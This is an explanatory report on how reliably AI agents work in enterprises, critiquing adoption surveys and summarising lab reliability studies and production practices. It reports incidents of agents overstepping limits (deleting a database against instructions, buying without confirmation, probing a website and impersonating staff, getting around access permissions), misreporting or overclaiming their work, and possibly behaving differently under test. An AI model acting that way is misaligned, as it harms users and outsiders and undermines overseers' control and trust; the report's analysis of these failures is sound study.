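For *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), the consultancy Deloitte surveyed 3,235 directors and executives in 24 countries in August and September 2025. All were directly involved in their companies' AI projects. The survey asked them to estimate what percentage of their AI experiments, such as pilots and test cases, had moved into production, and 25% of respondents answered 40% or more. That 25% is easy to mistake for the share of experiments that reached production.

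The 25% is a share of respondents, so it only loosely limits the share of experiments that reached production. If the top quarter each moved exactly 40% of their experiments into production and everyone else moved none, the average would be 10%. If the top quarter moved all of theirs and everyone else moved just under 40%, the average would be nearly 55%. Both averages also give a company with two experiments the same weight as one with 200.

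Lenovo's 46% lies inside this range but near the top. If respondents below the 40% line averaged 20%, and those above it averaged 60%, the overall average would be 30%. For Deloitte's respondents to average 46%, nearly everyone below the line would have to be close to it, or those above it would have to have launched nearly all their experiments. The two surveys may have reached different kinds of company, or respondents may have counted different things as experiments. The gap suggests that neither figure is reliable enough to quote to the nearest per cent.

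Deloitte also found that 54% of respondents expected to have at least 40% of their experiments in production within three to six months. The share of companies at that level would have to more than double by March 2026 for this to happen. Deloitte warns in the same report that a project planned for three months can take 18 months once engineers discover how hard it is to connect to existing systems. The 54% figure is better evidence of managers' confidence than of what companies went on to do.

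Reply's *From POC Graveyard to Production* cites a statistic of the same form from S&P Global, a financial-information company. In S&P Global's 2025 survey of more than 1,000 companies, 42% had abandoned most of their AI initiatives. That figure is the share of companies, not the share of initiatives that failed. A company that dropped six small experiments out of ten and kept the four most valuable would be among the 42%.

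### Agents that companies withdrew after launch

Most of these surveys don't cover what happens after launch. *The AI Production Paradox* (2026), by the communications company Sinch, does, and is the source of the 74% rollback figure mentioned earlier. In January 2026, Sinch surveyed 2,527 people responsible for their organisation's use of AI in customer communications, all at director level or above in organisations with at least 1,000 staff (*About “The AI Production Paradox” research*, 2026). The report found that 62% of organisations had an AI agent live with customers, and the 74% is a share of those. The most common reason for a rollback, at 31%, was that an agent had exposed customers' personal data. Another 22% cited invented answers or damage to the brand.

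The rate was higher, at 81%, among organisations that described their guardrails as fully mature. Guardrails are limits and checks that a company puts around an agent, such as a filter that blocks replies containing card numbers. One would expect companies with more guardrails to have fewer withdrawals.

Sinch's main explanation is better detection. A company that scans every reply for personal data will find leaks that a less careful competitor misses, so it will also withdraw more agents. Some of the survey's other results fit this explanation. For example, technical leaders reported rollbacks more often than business leaders (77% compared with 69%), so respondents' answers depend partly on how close they are to the system.

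Alternatively, the well-guarded agents may really have failed more often. Companies may build strict guardrails because their agents handle riskier work, or the guardrails may miss the faults that matter. Daniel Morris, Sinch's chief product officer, argues that mature teams would roll back less if governance were the solution, and blames unreliable data, workflows and connections between systems. The industry figures also fit poorly with the detection theory. Technology companies, which ought to be good at monitoring software, reported the lowest rollback rate, 66%. In financial services, where the companies with the most mature guardrails were also the furthest along, the rate was 69%.

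The wording of the question allows two more explanations. Respondents in Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) reported whether a deployed agent had "ever" been rolled back or shut down because of a governance failure. A company with more agents has had more chances to answer yes. If each agent had an independent 20% chance of being withdrawn, a company with six agents would have a 74% chance of at least one rollback (1 − 0.8^6), and a company with eight would have an 83% chance. The whole gap between 74 and 81% could come from mature companies running one or two more agents each. Alternatively, a rollback may have prompted some companies to build the guardrails that made them mature. For example, a company that shut down an agent in March for leaking a customer's address, then spent the summer building guardrails, would be in the mature group by January.

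Choosing between these readings would require knowing how many agents each company had and when it withdrew any. Independent reviewers would also need to check the same number of conversations from each company, for example 1,000, to compare the rates of serious errors directly, including errors the companies had missed.

Sinch concludes that customers need better communications infrastructure, which it sells. It reports that satisfaction with that infrastructure correlated at 0.52 with confidence in deploying AI (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), the strongest correlation among 4,656 pairs of variables. But both variables are opinions, and a manager who is positive about one thing may be positive about the other. Confidence was also a poor guide to results in this survey, since 75% of the confident respondents had experienced a rollback.

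### Surveys in which almost everyone succeeds

Jitterbit (2026), which sells software that connects and automates business systems, surveyed companies that had already begun using AI. Only 2.5% reported a failed project or a negative return, and 78% of projects were delivering moderate or high value. Jitterbit wrote that it "did not find that 95% — or even 40% — of AI projects were failing". The 40% may refer to Gartner's (2025) forecast that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027.

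Jitterbit's two results are less consistent than they look, because one is about organisations and the other about projects. If 78% of projects were delivering at least moderate value, 22% were not, which is about six of the average respondent's 28 agents. A company with six disappointing agents could still truthfully say that its use of AI hadn't failed. The survey also left out companies that had not begun using AI, and was unlikely to reach those that had tried it and given up.

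Other sellers of AI report similar success. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* (2026), based partly on a survey of more than 500 technical leaders, 80% of organisations reported a measurable return. FutureCIO (2026) describes a Forrester study for Boomi, a data-integration software company, in which 86% of organisations had deployed agents. Forrester surveyed leaders at organisations that were already scaling up their pilots, which partly explains the high rate.

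The same people can give answers that suggest AI projects mostly succeed or mostly fail. When the consultancy Bain surveyed executives in 2025, they said that 80% of generative AI use cases had met or exceeded expectations, but only 23% could tie AI projects to new revenue or lower costs. A journalist could cite that survey for an 80% success rate or a 77% failure rate. Lenovo's Asia-Pacific report similarly states that 94% of companies using AI found that it met expectations, but that fewer than 10% of proofs of concept had met their predefined business goals. The second figure comes from a separate IDC survey, but the first would be high anyway if managers had expected most experiments to fail.

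### How many companies have agents at all

The consultancy McKinsey runs one of the largest regular surveys of AI in business. Its 2025 edition had 1,993 participants in 105 countries, according to OIC's summary. Of these, 88% said their organisations used AI (this figure is unrelated to the 88% failure rate), and 61% reported no effect on company-wide operating profit. According to VoxBooster, the survey also found that 62% of organisations were at least experimenting with agents and 23% were scaling one up somewhere in the business. If the 62% includes the 23%, as the wording implies, 37% of the organisations that had tried agents were scaling one up. Like the quarter in the NANDA chart, this is the share of organisations with at least one success.

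The share of organisations with agents in use varies widely between surveys taken about a year apart.

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, 2025 (cited by HyperSense Software) | Organisations of all degrees of interest | 11% using agents in production |
| Gartner, 2026 (cited by HyperSense Software) | Chief information officers and technology executives | 17% have deployed agents |
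| Lenovo, 2026 | Chief information officers | 21% use agents |
| McKinsey, 2025 (cited by VoxBooster) | Organisations in many countries | 23% scaling up an agent |
| Sinch, 2026 | Large companies, about customer communications only | 62% have an agent live |
| Forrester for Boomi, 2026 (cited by FutureCIO) | Leaders already scaling up pilots | 86% have deployed agents |

The figures in the first four rows are reasonably close, given that "using", "deployed" and "scaling" mean different things. The last two come from groups that were already much more likely to have agents. The figures also depend on what counts as an agent. The Forrester analysts exclude what they call "agentish" chatbots, while a customer-service manager may well count a chatbot with a few added tools.

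National statistical offices have less at stake than any of these firms. Eurostat and the US Census Bureau regularly ask large samples of businesses whether they use AI, and they include the small businesses that Sinch and Lenovo leave out. Their figures are a better guide to how widely businesses use AI. But a business that answers "no" may never have tried AI or may have abandoned a pilot, so even a perfectly accurate adoption rate wouldn't show how many pilots fail.

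### What managers' answers can support

Surveys are fairly good evidence about the obstacles companies face, because firms with competing interests keep reporting the same ones. Deloitte's respondents named workers' lack of skills as the biggest barrier to fitting AI into existing work. Lenovo's report for Asia and the Pacific lists poor data, difficulty connecting to existing systems, high costs and a shortage of specialists. HyperSense Software describes a more mundane problem from its own projects, where engineers finish a connection to a client's system but it never runs because nobody has arranged access.

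The ranking of obstacles is less trustworthy. Steve Lucas, Boomi's chief executive, says the trust problem with agents is "really a data problem", and Boomi sells software that connects data. Lenovo recommends a mix of cloud and on-site computing, and it sells the hardware. Managers also have reasons to prefer some answers, since it is easier to blame old software than to admit that a project they championed was a bad idea.

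Repeated surveys are also useful for showing the direction of change, because a general bias towards optimism would affect both years and partly cancel out in the comparison. Deloitte found that the share of workers with approved AI tools rose from under 40% to around 60% in a year, and that the share of leaders who called AI's effect on their company transformative rose from 12% to 25%. But the share of workers with access who used the tools every day stayed about the same, at under 60%. In IDC's research for Lenovo, the share of companies still planning or in the earliest phase of adoption fell from 65% to 43%.

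None of these surveys provides a failure rate per project. Measuring one would require checking the same pilots again a year or two later, including those whose managers had left the company. IDC comes closest, because it asked about numbers of projects, but its rates of 12% and 46% are too far apart to use as a single starting point. They also mix simple AI systems with agents, so they can't show whether agents are more or less likely than other software to reach production.

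## Laboratory tests of how reliably AI agents work

To handle a refund, an AI agent has to find the order, read the returns policy, look at the photograph, work out the amount and make the payment, and a mistake at any step can make the result wrong. Suppose a job takes 20 steps, and the agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, regardless of how the other steps went. The chance that it gets all 20 right is 0.99^20, or about 82%. At 95% per step, that chance falls to about 36%. To get all 20 steps right in 99% of jobs, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

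Short tasks hide how unreliable an agent is. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right has a 77% chance of completing a five-step demonstration without an error.

The calculation assumes that one wrong step ruins the job and that steps go wrong independently. Neither assumption fits agents very well, so a company can't use an agent's success rate on single steps to work out how often it will finish a whole job. Researchers have to test whole jobs, preferably running each one several times.

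### Mistakes that agents repair

An agent that notices a mistake can go back and fix it. If an agent gets 95% of its steps right at first and repairs four out of five of its mistakes, only 1% of its steps stay wrong, and it finishes 82% of 20-step jobs instead of 36%.

Mistakes can also cluster in difficult jobs. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes in 80% of jobs but gets only 75% of steps right in the other 20%. It still gets 95% of steps right on average, and it finishes about 80% of jobs because its mistakes are concentrated in a few jobs rather than spread across many.

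Agents recover well when a tool breaks and returns an error. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) deliberately made agents' tools fail with a probability of 20%, using faults such as timeouts and rejected logins. Most models did nearly as well on customer-service tasks as they had with working tools, and their performance dropped only slightly on more open-ended research tasks.

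Another test uses the strategy game Slay the Spire, in which a player makes a long series of decisions and can survive many bad ones. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report results from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty. If a game took 500 decisions and a single wrong one lost the game, the model would have to get 99.996% of them right, so it much more likely made mistakes and still won. At the hardest difficulty, where mistakes are more likely to lose the game, the model won 17%, compared with an estimated 85% for the best human players.

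Office work has both kinds of mistakes. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave models 150 customer-support tasks at CoreCraft, an invented online shop for computer parts. The researchers work for Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. In one task, a customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the shop's database spelled "VortexLabs". Three models searched for the name with a space, found nothing, and told the customer that the shop didn't stock the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspect and searched by product name instead. Ritchie and colleagues consistently saw the stronger models change course like this, but not the weaker ones.

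However, most of the stronger models' failures produced no visibly odd result. The researchers asked GPT-5 to find support tickets that staff should have filed as returns. One came from a parent who learned only when the package arrived that their son had used their card without permission. GPT-5 read the ticket but left it out, apparently without connecting the refund request with the delivery. The database contained nothing that would have shown the model its mistake. In another task, a customer wrote that the name on her account should be Sarah Kim, to help the shop find it, and GPT-5 took this as an instruction to change the name.

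The best model in the study, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the tasks in December 2025. Newer models would probably do better, but the distinction between mistakes with and without a warning still applies to them. In an October 2026 test, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. In this case the missing answers were a clear warning, but GPT-6 Astra misread them and presented them as an important finding about those models (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

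So the simple formula is too pessimistic about broken tools, but an agent that copes with a failed payment service may not notice that it has misunderstood the customer. An early misunderstanding can also make later steps worse. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent that reads a reworded question slightly differently may run a different web search, then build on whatever it finds.

### Two agents with the same success rate

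Most tests of agents report average success, which can hide how reliable an agent is. Suppose agent A always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while agent B has a 90% chance of succeeding on any task. If each agent tries every task once, both will score about 90%.

The difference appears when testers repeat the tasks. A succeeds eight times in a row on 90% of tasks, while B's chance of doing so on a given task is 0.9^8, or about 43%. The share of tasks that an agent completes in all *k* attempts is called pass^*k*, and the share it completes at least once is called pass@*k*. With eight attempts, B scores higher than A on pass@*k* because it almost never fails all eight. Pass@*k* suits a mathematician who needs one correct proof and can check it, but not a customer who gets only one refund decision.

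Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's consistency using the variance of its outcomes. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 0.25, when *p* is 0.5. They divide the variance by 0.25 and subtract the result from 1, which gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), or (2*p* − 1)^2. They then average this score over all the tasks. Agent A scores 1 on every task because its *p* is always 1 or 0. Agent B's *p* is always 0.9, so it scores (1.8 − 1)^2, or 0.64, on every task.

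| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks completed in all eight attempts | 90% | 43% |
| Tasks completed at least once in eight attempts | 90% | Almost 100% |
| Consistency, the mean of (2*p* − 1)^2 | 1 | 0.64 |

An agent that failed every task would also score 1, so the score means little without the success rate. Measured scores also come out a little high, because testers estimate *p* from only a few attempts. With five attempts at each task, as in the Princeton study, agent B would score about 0.71 on average, and an agent that succeeded half the time on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0.

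In the invented kitchen-appliance shop, each agent would get 200 of the 2,000 daily refund requests wrong, so a customer who knew nothing else would have no reason to prefer either one. The managers would prefer Agent A because they could work around its failures. If those all involved gift cards, for example, testers would find this out quickly, and the shop could send gift-card refunds to a clerk. Agent B's failures have no pattern, so it might handle a request correctly when a clerk tests it, then give the next customer with the same request a different answer.

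Agent B's one advantage is that repetition can make it more accurate. If the shop ran it three times on each request and took the majority answer, it would be right 97% of the time, provided that the attempts were independent and there were only two possible answers. Running agent A three times would produce the same mistakes each time.

### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University borrowed their idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and car-making. Besides average performance, engineers in these industries check whether a machine does the same thing each time, how it copes with disturbances, whether it fails predictably, and how much damage a failure can do. The researchers turned these questions into four dimensions of reliability, with twelve measures in total.

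| Dimension | Measures | What the researchers check |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, use of resources | Whether repeated runs end the same way, take similar steps and cost about the same |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed environment, reworded instructions | How much of the agent's usual success rate it keeps under each disturbance |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
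| Safety | Compliance, severity of harm | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the worst breach is |

To measure predictability, the researchers asked the agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks it rates 80. Discrimination is the chance that a task it completed got a higher confidence than a task it failed. Hospitals use the same measure, called the "area under the curve", to judge sepsis alarms. An agent that answered "90" after every task and was right 90% of the time would have perfect calibration but no discrimination. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and result, reflects both.

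The version of the study presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and the first half of 2026. The newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

The researchers tested each model on two benchmarks. From GAIA, they used 165 research questions for a general assistant, which may have to browse the web, open files and combine what it finds. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer-service worker, talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24, such as mistakes in the answer key.

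The researchers ran every task five times under identical conditions. They then ran the tasks with failing tools, with instructions reworded in five ways, and with small changes to the environment, such as a database that returned its fields in a different order or wrote dates differently. Where a model had a setting for randomness, they set it to zero, so the remaining variation came from things like rounding errors and the load on the supplier's computers. A company that allows more randomness might see less consistent results.

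### How far reliability lagged behind accuracy

Across models released over 24 months, accuracy (the share of tasks completed) rose steadily on both benchmarks. Overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that agents have fewer ways to go wrong on τ-bench's airline tasks than on GAIA's more open-ended questions about the web.

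The gains were also uneven. Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's Claude models, and the newest models broke far fewer rules. Outcome consistency stayed low in every model, including the latest, so an agent that solved a task once often failed on another attempt. Agents tended to choose similar types of action each time but take them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a problem in more ways.

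In the robustness tests, broken tools and rearranged databases had little effect on most models, but, oddly, some did markedly worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. Rewording lowered performance most on GAIA. People reword requests far more often than payment systems fail, and a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" should get the same service.

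The results for discrimination matter most to a company that wants clerks to check only the doubtful cases. On τ-bench, most models' confidence barely distinguished the tasks they got wrong from those they got right, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed even a modest separation. Suppose the shop's agent gets 200 of 2,000 refunds wrong, and the clerks have time to check the 400 it is least confident about. Those 400 would include all 200 mistakes if the agent's confidence ranked the refunds perfectly, but only about 40 if its confidence were no better than chance.

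How slowly reliability rises depends partly on how the overall score is calculated. The score gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and predictability, and the first two are each an average of three parts. Outcome consistency, on which agents A and B differ, therefore makes up only a ninth of the total. Resistance to tool faults and to a changed environment makes up two-ninths, and most models were already close to the maximum on these, so they had little room to improve. Another two-ninths depend on whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time, which matters more to an auditor or an accountant than to a customer. The small overall gain is therefore weaker evidence than the low outcome consistency, which doesn't depend on any weighting.

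Measuring reliability separately adds less as agents become more accurate, because a very accurate agent has to be consistent. Under the consistency formula, an agent with an average success rate of *a* can't score below (2*a* − 1)^2, so the possible range is 0.64 to 1 at 90% success, and 0.96 to 1 at 99%. Agents A and B are at opposite ends of the 90% range. Rabanser and colleagues accept that the distinction between accuracy and reliability disappears at perfect accuracy, but they point out that models were still far from it on realistic tasks. As models improve, the gap between A and B will close on today's benchmarks but remain on harder work.

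### Why safety has its own score

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall average because a good average can hide a rare disaster. To calculate their safety score, they multiply the chance that the agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does, then subtract the result from 1. A low-severity breach counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1.

An agent that behaves perfectly in 99% of tasks and does something terrible in the other 1% has a safety score of 0.99. If it scores 0.8 on each of the other three dimensions, its average over all four is 0.8475, compared with 0.85 for an agent with the same other scores that never breaks a rule. Nobody choosing between the two would notice that difference, so the researchers treat any fall in safety as a reason for concern, however good the other scores are.

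Keeping the score separate only partly solves the problem, because the score combines how often breaches happen with how serious they are. An agent that makes a minor breach in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that makes a serious breach in 1% of tasks, because 0.04 × 0.25 equals 0.01 × 1. A bank could accept the agent with minor breaches but not the other, so it would have to look at the breaches themselves.

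On τ-bench, every model's most common breach was a wrong charge or refund. Serious breaches were rare, but 26 tasks are far too few to show that an agent never commits one. The researchers used an older model, GPT-4o, to read the records and decide what counted as a breach. It may have missed some that a person would have caught, particularly in the work of more capable models.

The study opens with three failures in real use: a Replit coding agent deleted a company's database against instructions, an OpenAI agent bought something without asking the user to confirm, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have revealed each weakness before release. That is plausible, but they matched the measures to failures they already knew about and did not test the three systems.

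They also tested each benchmark with only one scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions. A better scaffold might get more reliable results from the same model. Errors in the answer key can affect results just as much. Accuracy was significantly higher on the 26 sound airline tasks than on the full set of 50, and calibration improved the most. An agent that is sure of a correct answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong.

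### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested newer models on work that somebody needed. In October 2026 its researchers gave six models 11 tasks from the group's own work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and experiment design. Mantell and Stewart write that each model got roughly what a new employee would get, including its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no help.

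Epoch's staff marked the results against the standards they apply to one another. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues explain that this was still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. Fable 5.1, for instance, had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but drew a chart with far too much information.

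A model that scores 65% on individual requirements can still rarely meet all of them in one piece of work. If a report has ten requirements and the model meets each one 65% of the time, independently, it will meet all ten about once in 75 attempts. Requirements are not fully independent, since a model that has understood the question is likely to meet several of them together, but the chance of meeting them all still falls as their number grows, as it does with the 20 steps.

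Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on the index that Epoch compiles from many benchmarks. A company choosing between them by that index would have expected little difference. If a task had ten independent requirements, a model that met each of them 82% of the time would meet them all in about 14% of attempts, roughly ten times as often as one that met each 65% of the time.

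The same work can also pass or fail depending on whom the agent is supposed to replace. Two Claude models that analysed a data centre, for example, reached the level that Epoch expects of a contractor. Hong found that models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so it is risky to let an agent decide whether its work is finished.

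*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a similar weakness. Epoch asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time and achieved 15% of the paper's improvement. Owen and Bye conclude that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D, but will claim that it can.

No model passed any of Epoch's tasks, but the share of tasks passed doesn't measure the share of Epoch's work that AI can do. Before publishing the October results, the researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If the researchers remove tasks once a model can do them, the remaining tasks are bound to be ones that models fail. The test is still good evidence that the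 models couldn't do certain jobs. It can't show how consistent a model is, because it covered only eleven tasks at a single organisation, with one attempt at each. Fable 5.2 might have passed some of them on a second try.

The Remote Labor Index covers many more types of work and scores only whole projects. Human judges compare an agent's work with a professional's on real freelance jobs, such as architectural drawings, animation and web apps, and count the share that a paying client would accept. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8%. Part of the increase may come from better scaffolds, which the Center introduced along with the newer models. The score is still low, but it has risen sixfold, so a company that gave up on using agents for such work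 after an early pilot should probably test them again.

### Task length at 50% and at 80% success

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to an agent. Agents usually succeed more often on tasks that take people a few minutes than on those that take all day, so METR fits a curve of success rate against task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This length is the time a person would need, and the agent may take much less.

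In November 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from the same month, had a shorter 50% horizon (about 2 hours 40 minutes) but a slightly longer 80% horizon (32 minutes). Opus 4.5 was therefore better for someone who can discard half the results, but not clearly better for someone who needs most of them to be right. Both models are a year old, and newer ones can complete much longer tasks, but any agent's 80% horizon will be shorter than its 50% horizon.

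The risk of a fatal mistake compounds over longer tasks, which explains some of the gap. If an agent has the same small chance of such a mistake in every minute's worth of work, and succeeds on half of the tasks of length *h*, it succeeds on a share 0.5^(*t*/*h*) of tasks of length *t*. That share is 80% when *t* is about a third of *h*, which for Opus 4.5 would be 93 minutes. The actual task length at which it succeeded 80% of the time was less than a third of those 93 minutes.

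The most likely reason is that task length is only a rough guide to difficulty. Opus 4.5 completed some tasks that take people many hours and failed others that take less than one. Its success rate therefore fell slowly as tasks got longer, so it reached 80% only on tasks much shorter than those where it reached 50%. This looks more like agent A than agent B, because the model's failures depended on the kind of task as well as the number of steps. To tell the two apart properly, METR would have to compare repeated attempts at the same task.

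The curve also shows how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to complete them reliably. METR's curve has roughly the form 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where a smaller *b* means a slower fall. If *b* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if *b* is 0.6, it is a tenth. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would then have an 80% horizon of between one hour and two and a half hours. Its 99% horizon would be between 17 seconds and six minutes. Figures that far along the curve are unreliable, because a few badly marked tasks could change them completely. Even at 50%, METR's margin of error for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to more than 20. Still, an agent that can do a day's work half the time may not be able to do ten minutes' work almost every time, which is what a shop would need from an agent that handles refunds.

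### What is missing from the laboratory

In most of these tests, mistakes have no real consequences. The customers in τ-bench are simulated, so a refund of the wrong amount lowers a score but nobody loses money. Benchmarks usually count a misspelled reply and a leaked address as one failure each, unless their designers add a separate measure of harm. Models may also behave differently when a task looks like a test.

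Agents can also affect outsiders during a test. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an incident report about three events in October 2026, in which agents in another organisation's evaluation probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. They did not access any private data. A company testing an agent with internet access could cause similar trouble for outsiders before any customer uses the agent.

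Laboratory data is usually tidier than a company's own. CoreCraft's designers asked people with customer support experience to make its records and tasks realistic, and a missing space in a brand name still caused three models to fail. A shop that has changed its software twice in ten years may list the same supplier under five names and have a returns policy that staff know is out of date. Rabanser and colleagues made only fairly mild changes to the environment, and they acknowledge that these did not include a move to a new database structure or a new version of a tool. The near-perfect robustness scores are therefore a poor guide to how agents will perform after the shop's next software update.

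The tests also mostly leave out people, which can make agents look worse than they would be in use. The models Epoch tested had one attempt and nobody to ask, whereas a new employee who misunderstood the brief would probably find out from a colleague within the hour. Companies can also limit an agent to a few steps or have someone approve its work, as many of those with agents in production do. Rabanser and colleagues note that programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants despite their unreliability, because a person reads the code before it takes effect. They think an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable working on its own. Whether a given test score justifies a rollout can therefore depend on whether staff will still be there to check the agent's work.

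## AI agents already in production

Most AI agents that companies were using by 2025 did short pieces of work and then waited for a person. The best evidence comes from Pan and colleagues, who between April and November 2025 interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents. They received 306 valid responses and concentrated on the 86 that described agents in pilot or production. Respondents could skip questions, so each of the main percentages is based on fewer than 86 responses.

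| Finding | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 survey respondents |
| People check whether its output is correct | 74% | 31 survey respondents |
| It mainly serves people, not other software | 92.5% | 67 survey respondents |
| It uses an off-the-shelf model without retraining | 70% | 20 interviewed teams |
| The team has no formal benchmark | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |

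Some of these groups are very small. The 74% is 23 of 31 respondents, so even if they were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from 57% to 86%. Respondents could choose more than one way of checking, and about half used a second language model as a judge, often alongside human reviewers.

Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main obstacle to building agents. Only 29 people answered the survey question about challenges, and 11 of them (38%) ranked "core technical performance" as their biggest. That category covered speed and the capacity to serve more users as well as reliability. The interviews are stronger evidence, because teams in very different businesses described the same trouble checking their agents' work.

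### How teams make agents reliable enough

Agents behave inconsistently in laboratory tests, but companies manage to depend on them, mostly by restricting what the agents can do. Sixteen of the 20 teams set the order of the main tasks in advance and let the agent decide only how to do each one.

One team's agent helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for a treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identifies risks, in that order. A second model scores how confident it is in each answer. Experts check the answers with low scores and a random sample of the rest. The team needs these checks because its other feedback comes only after a hospital has lost money or a patient's approval has been delayed.

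Because the order is fixed, engineers can test each stage separately, and a nurse who finds a mistake knows where to look. But the agent can't change its plan when a case doesn't fit. If the real problem is that the insurer has the wrong date of birth, for example, a person will probably have to notice.

The random sample is useful mainly for measuring how often the agent is wrong. Suppose the second model passes 900 answers as confident, 18 of them are wrong, and experts check 45 of the 900 at random. The experts have about a 60% chance of finding at least one mistake, but on average 17 of the 18 wrong answers still go out.

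Another team gives much more freedom to its agent, which converts old programs for Spark, software that processes large amounts of data, to a newer version. It was the only one of the 20 that could explore without a set plan, and it did so in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the system where mistakes do no damage. Its code has to pass automated tests before it can join the live system, so a failed attempt uses only computing time and the agent can try again. But few jobs have such tests. A program can't check whether refusing a refund was fair, for example, and even good tests miss faults that nobody thought to test for.

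Limiting the number of steps between checks involves a similar trade-off. Suppose an agent gets 95% of its steps right, one wrong step spoils the work, and a clerk spots every mistake. If the clerk checks a 20-step job only at the end, the agent needs 2.8 attempts on average, or 56 steps. If the clerk also checks at the halfway point and sends back only the faulty half, the agent needs about 33 steps. With a check after every five steps, it needs 26. But the clerk's checks rise from 2.8 to 3.3 and then to 5.2 per job, so the company saves cheap computing time but uses more expensive staff time. The extra checks are worthwhile if a mistake could take effect before the end of the job, such as a payment to the wrong customer.

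Many teams have time for these checks because nobody needs an instant answer. Two-thirds of the surveyed agents could take minutes or longer to respond. Interviewed teams said such agents were still about ten times faster than the people who had done the work before.

Limits on an agent's access don't always hold. One team gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, but found that the agent could get around them when a tool and a document had conflicting permissions. Six other teams used a simpler protection and let the agent read but not change anything. One of those agents diagnoses faults in live computer systems and writes a report, and an engineer makes the repair. This prevents the agent from deleting a database, but a wrong report can still mislead the engineer.

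### Why a newer model can break a working agent

Engineers who run an agent for months tailor its instructions to how one model behaves. Pan and colleagues found that switching to a newer model, which behaves differently, can break an agent that worked well. For this reason, one team that builds a software-development assistant kept older models running beside the new ones. Retraining a model on a team's own data makes the problem worse, because the team has to pay to do it again for the next version. This is one reason most teams used off-the-shelf models and put their effort into the instructions.

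Suppose the first model in the invented kitchen-appliance shop approved refunds too readily, so an engineer added the instruction "if in doubt, refuse". A newer model that follows instructions more strictly might then refuse every customer who has lost a receipt. A trivial formatting difference can also stop all refunds, for example if the new model writes "£34.99" when the payment program expects "34.99".

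An upgrade can do harm even when the new model makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the old model would get 200 of the 2,000 daily requests wrong, all of them involving gift cards. The shop sends every gift-card request to a clerk, so no customer gets a wrong decision from the agent. The new model would get only 140 wrong, raising accuracy from 90% to 93%, but 100 of those errors would be on requests that don't involve gift cards, so 100 customers a day would get a wrong decision.

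A team could catch a bad model upgrade by running the old and new models on a few thousand past requests with known answers. That is a formal benchmark, and three-quarters of the interviewed teams didn't have one. They compared versions on live users, asked experts or waited for feedback, so some presumably learned about a bad upgrade from their customers.

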